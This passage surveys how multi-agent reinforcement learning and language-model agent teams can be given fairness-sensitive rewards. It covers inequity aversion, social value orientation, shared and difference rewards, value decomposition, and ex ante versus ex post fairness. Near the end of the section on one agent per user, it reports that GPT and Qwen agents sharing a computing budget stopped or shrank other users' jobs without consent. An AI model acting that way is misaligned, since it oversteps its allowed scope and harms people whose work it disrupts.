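| Agents | Total return | Lowest agent's return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 37 |
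| Inequity-averse, comparing past rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Inequity-averse, with estimated rewards and a look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |

Inequity aversion nearly quadrupled the total, which is good support for the 2018 result. But it worked only with a weak penalty for being ahead. With a strong penalty, the agents stopped eating and harvested nothing, as one would expect if the penalty a leading agent receives for eating an apple is larger than the reward.

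The agents in the last row never see the others' rewards. Each learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies this model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate their rewards. It also adds an estimate of what each agent will earn from its current position, which narrows the apparent gap between an agent that has just cleaned the river and the others. Each of the five agents eventually did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The method requires access to the others' observations during training, and its predictions are most reliable when all agents have the same reward function.

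Cooperation in Cleanup collapsed when agents using inequity aversion with the look-ahead could each see only a 15-by-15 window. Removing the look-ahead partly restored it. The agents were estimating the others' prospects from different parts of the map, so they reacted to differences in prospects that did not exist.

In Harvest, seven inequity-averse agents that compared past rewards had an average total reward of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish agents. Only fines can produce such a negative total. The 95% interval extends 4,576 either side of the average, so results varied widely between runs. The result suggests that envy is a risky preference to give to a whole group when a fine takes fifty times as much reward from its target as from the agent imposing it. It does not directly contradict Hughes and colleagues' result for one envious agent in a group of five, because the group size,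 algorithm and number of inequity-averse agents all changed.

Larger groups also did worse in Cleanup. The total reward for agents that compared past rewards fell from 820 with three agents to 345 with seven.

Inequity aversion also does not always spread the burden of cooperation. In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever, taking a penalty of 1 each, so that the others can leave and receive a reward of 10 each. Selfish agents never learned to do this. Inequity-averse agents reached the best possible total, 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Agents shared the task more evenly when each kept a record of everyone's rewards across episodes and discounted its own gains if it had been ahead. The total fell to about 13, but the lowest earner's average return rose from −1 to 1.27.

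Designers usually choose α and β by trying many values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead estimated a guilt weight from the reported happiness of 40 people who chose between safe and risky payoffs for themselves and a partner. Agents trained with the resulting weight, 1.118, chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. However, the weight's standard error was 7.39, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They also trained the agents with only one random seed.

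### Social value orientation and unequal agents

Social value orientation is another way to build concern for others into an agent's reward. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes the split between an agent's reward and the average reward of the others as an angle,

θᵢ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

If the agent gets all the reward, the angle is 0°, and if its reward equals the average of the others' rewards, the angle is 45°. The designer picks a target angle, and the agent loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from the target. Doubling everyone's reward leaves the angle unchanged but doubles every gap in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

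The target can differ between agents. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that groups with mixed targets learned a wider range of policies. Agents trained to respond to these varied policies sometimes did better with unfamiliar partners. The method is now a standard part of *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of nine social dilemma environments.

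Both approaches treat unequal rewards as a sign that somebody is behaving badly. This fails when agents differ in what they can earn. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator serves three. Comparing their sentences makes the cooperator look like the one taking advantage, because the defector is still worse off.

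They then trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. In this version, the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps. With inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for earning less than others that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. With social value orientation, the low earners used the beam on the high earners, since removing them narrowed the gap in rewards.

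Demir and colleagues' remedy is to rescale each agent's smoothed reward to

(current trace − lowest trace so far) / (highest trace so far − lowest trace so far)

before comparing agents. They also let the designer give stronger social penalties to agents with more influence, and let agents pass on estimates of how others are doing, so that nobody needs to see everyone's reward. With these changes, low earners in Harvest stayed active and no longer singled out high earners. In a two-agent game about collecting coins, agents learned to cooperate faster.

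Rescaling changes what the agents compare, though. An agent that has only ever earned a little counts as doing well when it is near its own maximum. This makes sense for detecting defection among agents with different abilities, but less so if the rewards measure what people receive, because it then hides inequality that a designer might want to reduce.

### Agents built on language models

Large language models can play these games without being trained on them, so they might cooperate without a special reward. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in new versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In Cleanup, for example, agents had to find out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Five copies of a model played five trials of up to 400 steps each. Each copy saw only its own score and kept notes between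 trials.

Most models earned more after the first trial as they discovered the rules, but cooperation did not last. In Cleanup, fewer agents did most of the cleaning as the trials went on. In Harvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept their orchards alive longest, but from the third trial on, the agents concluded in their notes that restraint did not benefit them because others took the apples.

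Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one group. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning, which greatly reduced its own return, while the models that cleaned least gained most. In Harvest, it gave up saving apples and ate them as quickly as the others. They sampled only three environments per game, but the pattern matches the earlier worry about exploitable agents.

Language models show something like inequity aversion in simple economic tests. In an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates α (envy) at 0.454 and β (guilt) at 0.542 for Google's Gemma model. People, by contrast, usually show more envy than guilt. Gemma's two weights add to 0.996, so if a group of agents had utilities with these weights, the sum of their utilities would give almost no weight to the highest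 earner's reward.

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models of the GPT-4o generation would pay to punish unfairness between strangers. An agent watched one player divide $30 with another, and could accept the split and keep $10, or spend part of that $10 to eliminate the first player's share. The agents' choices depended on how unfair the split was and how much the punishment cost. As with fines in Harvest, the punishment did not make the poorer player any better off.

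Standard preference tests are a poor guide to how models behave in social dilemmas. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 different personas and estimated how much weight each placed on its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict choices in three social dilemmas, but estimates from one dilemma did help predict choices in the others. A designer who wants to know how inequity-averse an agent is should therefore test it in a game similar to the one it will face.

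Developers can also change a language model's social preferences directly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on the choices implied by a utility function, although the functions represent self-interest and moral concern, not inequity aversion. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity while it runs. In a game where an investor decides how much money to entrust to another player, the vector raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2% of the investor's money, and reversing the vector lowered the average to 2.8%.

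Further training can unintentionally make models more selfish. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), models became greedy when they were each trained on their own reward in a social dilemma using ordinary reinforcement learning. A method called AdAlign, which takes the other agents' learning into account, produced agents that cooperated but punished greedy players. Each agent's objective was still to maximize its own reward, so agents can learn to cooperate and resist exploitation without a penalty for unequal rewards.

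## Would giving every agent the group total be enough?

Inequity aversion changes an agent's reward by comparing it with what the others earn. A simpler change is to give every agent the group's total reward. No agent can then gain by hurting the group, and the designer has no envy or guilt weights to tune. This approach can still fail if the total ranks outcomes badly or if the agents cannot learn from it.

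### Two prisoner's dilemmas

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Giving each agent the total instead makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other does, because an agent that cooperates gets 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 2 against a defector.

The bad result among selfish agents is therefore not evidence against the sum. Nash welfare, maximin, the Gini objective and the sum of square roots also rank mutual cooperation first, so the game gives no reason to prefer any of them to the sum. The poor results of selfish agents in Cleanup and Harvest aren't evidence against the sum either, because their total reward was low.

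If the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 7, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the total is 7 when exactly one agent defects and only 6 when both cooperate. Two agents that each receive the total therefore do best when one exploits the other, which makes their individual payoffs 7 and 0. Both agents are doing what the designer asked, so if the designer dislikes the result, the fault lies in using the sum as the objective. The total favours exploitation in any prisoner's dilemma where the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs add up to more than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation.

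The table shows what each agent receives in this game if the designer gives both of them the value of some group objective.

| Objective that both agents receive | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.46 | 2.65 | 2 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 2 and 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Nash welfare | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximin | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With square roots or the Gini objective, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. With Nash welfare or maximin, mutual cooperation is best, but an agent that expects the other to defect should also defect, since 1 is better than 0. The game is now a Stag Hunt, so two agents with identical rewards can get stuck defecting even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

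The case against the sum is weaker if the game repeats. Over two rounds, the agents could earn 7 each by taking turns exploiting each other, or 6 each by cooperating both times. Taking turns scores higher than steady cooperation under all five objectives. However, the sum gives taking turns, with returns of (7, 7), the same score as letting one agent exploit the other twice, with returns of (14, 0). This is not a flaw if one owner collects both agents' rewards.

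### How one agent's signal gets lost

Even if the designer wants the highest total, each agent still has to work out which of its own actions raised it, and this gets harder as the group grows.

Suppose each of N agents can either do its job, which adds 1 to the total, or skip it, which adds 0, and they all choose at random while they are learning. Doing the job always raises the total by 1, but the total also includes what the other N − 1 agents add, which varies with a standard deviation of √(N − 1)/2. In a group of five, agent 1 might do its job when only one other agent does, for a total of 2, and skip it when three others do theirs, for a total of 3, which would make skipping seem better based on those two steps.

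Averaging over many steps solves the problem, but larger groups need more steps. An agent needs about 4(N − 1) steps, half of them with each action, for the true difference of 1 to be twice its standard error.

| Agents | Effect of an agent's own action | Standard deviation caused by the others | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 17 | 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 101 | 1 | 5 | 400 |

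Giving every agent the mean instead of the total doesn't help, because it divides the effect and the noise by the same number. *Distributed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Directed Coordination Graph* (2022) derives a similar result for one class of learning algorithms. When these algorithms evaluate policies by the global value, the noise term in the bound on their learning time becomes the sum of all the agents' variances.

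Real teams have further difficulties. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that an agent often cannot see what its teammates are doing, so it receives "spurious" rewards for events it had no part in and cannot explain. The teammates also change their behaviour as they learn, so old evidence goes out of date.

A single central learner that controls all the agents avoids the confusion about who did what, but Sunehag and colleagues found that it often trained one agent and left the other idle. They call this the lazy agent problem. Once one agent has a useful policy, the other's experiments get in its way and lower the team's reward, so the learner stops experimenting with the second agent. In their example, a two-player football team learns from the number of goals it scores. The weaker player's shots have worse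 results on average, so that player learns not to shoot and never improves.

When a lazy agent receives the team's total, both it and its teammates would do better if it had learned to contribute. This makes it different from a free rider in a social dilemma, which gains by leaving the work to others.

### Difference rewards

One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference it made. If G is the group objective, agent i's difference reward is

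Dᵢ = G(what happened) − G(what would have happened without agent i's action).

To compute agent i's reward Dᵢ, the designer replaces its action with a fixed default, such as doing nothing, recalculates the group total G, and subtracts the result from the actual G. Agent i's choice doesn't affect the subtracted term, so any change in its action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. In the example with N agents, the subtraction removes the other agents' contributions, so agent i receives 1 for doing its job and 0 for skipping it, however large the group is.

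*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, a 1999 NASA report by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, tested this on 168 learning agents that each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, so the week has only 42 good places for the 168 agents. The report compared three rewards for each agent: an equal share of its own night's value, the total value for the week, and its difference reward.

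| Reward | Attendance in a typical example at week 2,000 | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of own night | Spread about evenly | 3.25 |
| Group total | Between the two | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | Six agents on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh | 13.05 |

Agents that received the total eventually reached the best result, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents that received difference rewards. Agents that received their own share got worse over time.

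The experiment also shows that difference rewards have little to do with fairness. With these rewards, the agents quickly found the arrangement with the highest total. If each night's value is divided among its visitors, that arrangement gives 36 agents about 0.37 each for the week and the 132 on the crowded night practically nothing, while the even spread gives everybody about 0.018. Difference rewards would also reproduce the exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 7. If defection is the default, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator receives a difference reward of 6 − 7 = −1.

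Working out what would have happened usually takes a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built one in which eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a randomly spreading fire. The simulator replays each step without one agent's firefighting but with the same random events, so luck doesn't affect the comparison. Moghaddasi trained teams with the same learning algorithm but different rewards. The burn score, which averages how long each part of the map burned, was 20.9% with difference rewards, lower than the 26.6% with a shared reward. In all eight pairs of runs, difference rewards also beat a simple local reward for treating land at the fire's edge.

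Many methods avoid the extra simulations by training a neural network, called a critic, to estimate each agent's contribution. In the wildfire task, this approach did no better than the shared reward. The four critics that Moghaddasi checked predicted the team's return well, with an R² of about 0.9, but their estimates of the credit for individual actions were 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. One agent's action changes the return so little that a critic can predict the total almost correctly and still be far off about that action's effect.

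### Difference rewards for other objectives

The formula does not require G to be a sum. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* defines difference rewards for any group objective, and the argument that raising Dᵢ raises G holds for all of them.

Suppose three robots will end an episode with returns of (6, 1, 5) if robot 1 does nothing. Robot 1 could take an item worth 4 for itself, which would make the returns (10, 1, 5), or help robot 2 get an item worth 3, which would make the returns (6, 4, 5).

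| Group objective | Value if robot 1 does nothing | Difference reward for taking | Difference reward for helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of square roots | 5.69 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 3, 2, 1 | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| Nash welfare | 30 | 20 | 90 |

Robot 1 should take the item under the plain sum and help under the other three objectives. Robot 3's return cancels out of the difference under the sum of square roots. Under the Gini objective, however, the reward for helping would fall from 9 to 6 if robot 3's return were 0 instead of 5.

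Moghaddasi can replay a single step because the total burn is a sum over steps. But Nash welfare and the Gini objective depend on the returns for the whole episode, so an exact difference reward is available only at the end of the episode, after replaying everything that followed the action.

### Value decomposition

Value decomposition needs no replays. The team receives one reward, and the learning algorithm works out for itself how to divide the credit. In Sunehag and colleagues' version, known as VDN, training goes as follows:

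1. Each agent's network takes that agent's own observations and gives a number to each of its possible actions.
2. The algorithm adds up the numbers for the actions the agents actually chose. The sum is its prediction of the team's future reward.
3. It compares this prediction with the reward the team receives plus its new estimate of what is still to come, and corrects all the networks to reduce the error.
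4. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest number. Because the prediction is a sum, these separate choices also give the highest predicted team reward.

Sunehag and colleagues trained pairs of agents on seven small maze tasks, with ten runs each. VDN did much better than a central learner or independent learners that received the team's reward. In a task about fetching objects, each agent's number rose just before that agent scored, although the environment gave no information about who had scored. Even with VDN, one agent became lazy in the hardest fetching maze unless the two shared network weights.

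A plain sum cannot represent a bonus for acting together. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a game in which one agent first chooses between two options. The safe option gives the team a reward of 7 whatever the agents do next. The other gives 8 if both agents then choose action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The best-fitting sum spreads the bonus over both agents' separate actions, so VDN, which uses such a sum, estimated the reward of 8 at 6.51 and preferred the safe option.

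QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function, restricted so that raising any agent's number never lowers the team's predicted value. A second network, which sees the full state during training, sets the function's weights and keeps them non-negative. Each agent can still choose its action alone, since picking the one with its highest number never lowers the team's predicted value. In combat tasks from the video game StarCraft II, QMIX learned faster and performed better than VDN.

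The restriction rules out tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same time. If both agents receive the total, the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 7 is one of these tasks, because defecting gives a total of 7 rather than 6 when the other agent cooperates, but 2 rather than 7 when the other agent defects. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that some problems do not allow such a factorization, so QMIX may approximate their values poorly.

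VDN adds up one number per agent to predict the team's value, however the designer has defined that value. The sum is not a group objective, because these numbers are not the agents' returns. Sunehag and colleagues do not require them to match any reward, and Rashid and colleagues say that an agent's number does not by itself estimate an expected return. In one of Sunehag and colleagues' tasks, each apple earns the team 10 if the first player eats it and only 1 if the second player does. Under the best policy, the second player eats the lemons that block the way, at −1 each, and leaves the apples alone. An algorithm that learns this policy has assigned credit correctly, but that does not settle whether the policy is fair to the second player.

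### Language-model teams trained on a shared reward

Recent results from training teams of language models together suggest that a shared reward often works without any division of credit. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a small model that could message each other. Each copy knew one private number, and the team succeeded if any copy submitted the complete sorted list. Teams succeeded 93% of the time with a shared reward, but only 13% when each copy earned a reward only for its own correct list.

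The individual reward had created a social dilemma. Sending a number helped only the other agents, so more and more agents waited to read their teammates' numbers first, and many stopped sending altogether. Individual and shared rewards worked about equally well in a maze that any agent could solve alone, where sending a message did not significantly disadvantage the sender. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 80 percentage points.

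Their shared reward gives the team 1 if at least one agent is right, minus a penalty of up to 0.25 for the text the team generated. They rejected a sum because it would give a larger team more reward just for its size, and an average because it would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue. If the owner needs one correct answer, four are no better, so a designer may have reason to give up the sum even when nobody cares about fairness between the agents.

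Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) went further in *Avalon-M1*, using a model with 120 billion parameters. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, and training adds up the whole organization's rewards and gives every agent the same credit. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The noise was evidently manageable with up to nine agents, though the researchers had a lot of data to average over, since each training batch began with 200 groups of 16 attempts. A single agent allowed to generate as much text as an organization recovered about four fifths of the organization's advantage, so most of that advantage came from extra computation, and the main benefit of organizations was speed.

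Training on a shared reward did not make the model cooperative in general. In a public goods game without punishment, it contributed an average of 81% of its money halfway through training but only 31% at step 150, and then recovered only to about half. In a Stag Hunt, the share of agents that took the risk of cooperating fell from 98% to 56%.

Other developers have been more cautious. Zarov and colleagues report that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2.5, trained only the agent that assigns the work and froze the rest, because training was unstable and it was unclear which agents deserved credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that those teams had up to 100 sub-agents, a size at which the worked example above would also lead us to expect trouble.

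An agent can become lazy in a team of two. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a trained pair in which one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning. During training, the reasoning agent increasingly copied or summarized the plan, or left its turn blank. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after.

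With only two agents, noise from teammates is an unlikely cause, and Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides the credit for a conversation by the number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both end in the right answer, each turn gets half the credit in the first and a quarter in the second. Training therefore favours short conversations, and an agent that contributes nothing keeps them short. Removing the division helped, and so did rewarding steps according to their measured influence on the next step. With these changes and a reward for knowing when to start again, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 58.4%, compared with 55.1% for a single trained agent.

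Researchers have also applied difference rewards to language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent from a team, keeps the others fixed and credits the removed agent with the change in the result. That change is harder to interpret than in the wildfire simulator. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) warns that removing one of a writing agent's usual inputs puts it in a situation that never occurs in use. The measured difference then depends partly on how well the writing agent handles the missing input.

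### One agent per user, or one for everyone

A shared reward requires somebody with authority over all the agents. When different people bring their own agents to a shared resource, each agent follows its own user's request, and there may be no group objective. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured the harm from this arrangement by comparing teams in which each user has an agent with a single coordinator that serves everyone. The study ran existing models, without any training, in 77 scenarios from four settings. The agents in each team could message each other.

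| Setting and measure | Claude Opus 5: coordinator | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share a queue for a software release: value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
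| Urgent patients share a full clinic calendar: patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a joint food order or booking. Groups with a coordinator honoured one user's explicit request about twice as often, and groups that could not exchange messages almost never did.

A coordinator differs from a team in more than its objective. It also sees every request, while a team has to pass information around, so the gap between them doesn't show how much separate goals alone hurt performance. The remedies that Paliskara and colleagues tried give a better idea. In the release queue, Opus 5 teams whose agents all knew the release manager's order of priorities, which is close to giving every agent the group objective, did about as well as teams with a leader. Teams with a leader reached 97% of the best possible value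 and beat the coordinator, so sharing the priorities was enough in this case.

Giving every agent the group total would not have been enough for the joint orders, where agents often paid before they had read their teammates' messages. When failed Opus 5 episodes were rerun, 45.5% succeeded without any change, 47.4% with a leader in charge of payment, and 73.1% when agents could not pay until they had read their messages.

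These teams also showed something like laziness, although nobody had trained them. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues suspect that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. Adding a leader told to create the most value improved the results at every group size, and teams with a leader did better than the coordinator when there were four or eight users.

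The computing budget also produced a real case resembling the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 7. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Within the same scenario, episodes with this interference usually had a higher total value than episodes without it. Rewarding agents in training for the total value of finished jobs would therefore probably encourage more interference.

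## Should fairness be judged before or after chance has played out?

Chance affects most learning agents' returns, because items appear at random, sensors fail and policies often pick actions at random. A designer who cares how reward is spread can apply the group objective before or after chance has played out. An ex ante criterion applies it to the agents' expected returns. An ex post criterion applies it to the returns the agents realize, then takes the expectation over all possible outcomes. The plain sum gives the same number both ways, since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Objectives that depend on how reward is spread can give opposite rankings under the two criteria, even with only two agents and one coin flip.

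### Diamond's coin

A designer has an item worth 4 that only one agent can use, and must either give it to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. The total is 4 either way. Harsanyi's independence axiom makes an impartial observer indifferent between the two options, as with the earlier flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing the coin is better, because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

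Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, which puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. Even someone who sees no value in the chances themselves has a reason to draw lots, because doing so guards against partiality.

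Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a group's decisions should meet the ordinary standards of rational choice, including independence. According to Mongin and Pivato, Amartya Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, because Diamond's example is a test of those standards. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, summarizes another of Harsanyi's replies, that a lottery doesn't make the allocation equal because one person still ends up with the good and the other with nothing.

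Harsanyi also argued that people have already been through a natural lottery, which gave them their talents. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer, and few people think that reshuffling everyone's genes at random would improve the world. Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but still think that chances matter. If people already had equal chances before birth, tossing the coin adds nothing. Their theory does not specify when to start counting chances, so it leaves open whether Bob has already had his chance.

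John Broome's reply keeps Harsanyi's axioms but changes how the outcomes are described. If it matters that Bob had a chance, then losing after a fair toss is a different outcome from losing without one, and the utilities should reflect the difference. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, adopts this as a working assumption. A designer can't easily do the same with rewards. An ordinary reward function scores what happens in an episode, but Bob's chance of winning depends on what could have happened instead. A policy that picks the winner at random and a policy that always picks Ann can produce the same sequence of states and actions, yet Broome's reply would require rewarding them differently.

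Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend Diamond by treating chances as goods. They suggest that a 50% chance of getting something is worth more than half as much as getting it for certain, so two such chances are together worth more than one certainty.

### Why not toss again?

Suppose the coin lands in Ann's favour. The controller still holds the item, and its choice between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin looks the same as before. A controller that always prefers the coin will keep tossing and never hand the item over.

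Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would make the chances unequal. If the controller tosses again whenever Ann wins, her chance falls to one quarter and Bob's rises to three quarters. Their expected returns are then 1 and 3, and the square roots of these add up to 2.73, compared with 2.83 for a single toss. The controller can keep the chances equal only by accepting the first result.

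Epstein and Segal build this into a formula. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3. The group objective is the product of the two expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which leaves the winner with a utility of 12 and the loser with 2. But if person 1 wins and the planner applies the product again from scratch, giving all the money to person 2 scores 10 × 3 = 30, while the planned split scores 12 × 2 = 24, so the planner abandons the plan.

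To prevent this, Epstein and Segal update the objective after the toss. If the coin had landed the other way, person 1 would have had 2 and person 2 would have had 12. The updated objective is equivalent to adding each person's forgone amount to what they can still get, then multiplying the two sums. The planned split now scores (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196, and giving all the money to person 2 scores (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180, so the planner keeps to the plan.

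Epstein and Segal drop the independence axiom for the group. They assume that when two options are equally good for the group but individuals disagree about which they prefer, a fair coin toss between them is better than either option. They also assume that choosing between two equally good options with odds of 1 to 2 is as good as choosing with odds of 2 to 1. Together with continuity and the Pareto principle, these conditions make the group objective a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities. For two agents, the product of expected returns (Nash welfare) is one such function, but the sum of their square roots is not.

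A controller that updates in this way must keep track of what each agent would have received if chance had gone differently. Peter Hammond, among others, holds that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Hayashi argues in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions* (2011) that this principle is unappealing for collective decisions.

Bradley and Stefánsson also discuss a harder case with a third person. With numbers like those above, the controller can give Carl an item worth 4 to him, or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it, in which case it is worth only 3.9 to the winner. Before the toss, the coin may seem better because it spreads the chances. After the toss, giving the item to Carl would be worth slightly more. Bradley and Stefánsson think a controller that values chances should still give it to the winner, because switching to Carl would destroy the benefit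 that the toss gave Ann and Bob.

### Four prospects

Diamond's case is one of several in which the order of operations matters. The table scores four prospects for Ann and Bob in four ways. Each prospect depends on one fair coin. Scores can be compared only within a column.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected sum | Sum of square roots of expected returns | Expected sum of square roots | Expected equal equivalent |
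|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed winner | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Coin flip | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 1 |
| Equal split | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Shared luck | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |

The last column uses what economists call the equally distributed equivalent, or equal equivalent for short. This is the return that, if both agents received it, would be as good as their actual returns. Under the sum of square roots, the equal equivalent of returns a and b is ((√a + √b)/2)². For (4, 0) this is 1, because √4 + √0 = √1 + √1. The score in the last column is the average of the equal equivalents for heads and tails.

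The expected sum ranks all four prospects equally. The ex ante criterion, the sum of the square roots of the agents' expected returns, ranks Fixed winner last, as Diamond wanted. But it gives Coin flip and Equal split the same score, even though Coin flip always leaves someone with nothing.

The expected sum of square roots is the usual ex post criterion. It ranks Equal split first, but it gives Shared luck the same score as Fixed winner, even though Ann and Bob always get equal amounts under Shared luck. The expected equal equivalent separates Equal split and Shared luck, which always end in equality, from Coin flip and Fixed winner, which never do. But it gives Coin flip and Fixed winner the same score, so Diamond's complaint applies to it too.

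### Fleurbaey's criterion

Fleurbaey argues for the expected equal equivalent by finding a serious defect in each of the other three approaches. The expected sum ignores how returns are spread. The defects in the other two approaches appear when the designer can also give Ann and Bob 1.5 each for certain. The sum of square roots for that option is 2.45.

The ex ante criterion ranks Coin flip, at 2.83, above the certain 1.5 each. But the sum of the square roots of the realized returns will be only 2 whichever way the coin lands, so the designer would be choosing an option that is sure to turn out worse by their own objective. Fleurbaey gives the example of a change in climate that is certain to make the distribution of well-being much worse, but may harm either the high latitudes or the low ones. The change is harmless under an ex ante criterion if nobody's expected well-being falls.

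The usual ex post criterion scores Shared luck at only 2 and ranks the certain 1.5 each higher, because the square root, which was supposed to penalize inequality, also penalizes risk. But both agents expect a reward of 2 from Shared luck, and neither will ever have more than the other, so a concern for equality can't justify overruling them.

The equal equivalent of the certain option is 1.5, which lies above the score of 1 for Coin flip and below the score of 2 for Shared luck. Fleurbaey's Theorem 1 shows that this is no accident. He assumes a fixed population, a single set of probabilities and returns that are comparable across agents, and he asks three things of a ranking:

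1. Dominance. If one option turns out better than another in every state of the world, it is better overall.
2. Pareto for equal risk. If all agents always get the same return as each other under both options, the option with the higher expected return is better.
3. Pareto for no risk. If no chance is involved and every agent gets more under one option, that option is better.

A continuous ranking that meets these conditions must order prospects by their expected equal equivalent. Replacing the returns in each state by their equal equivalent gives a new prospect that, by dominance, is as good as the original. All agents now have the same return in every state, so each agent's expected return is the expected equal equivalent of the original. By Pareto for equal risk, a prospect with a higher expected equal equivalent is therefore better.

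The theorem does not fix the degree of inequality aversion. If the equal equivalent is the mean return, the criterion reduces to the plain sum. The equal equivalent can also be the lowest return, or φ⁻¹ of the average of φ(R₁), …, φ(Rₙ) for a concave transform φ such as the square root.

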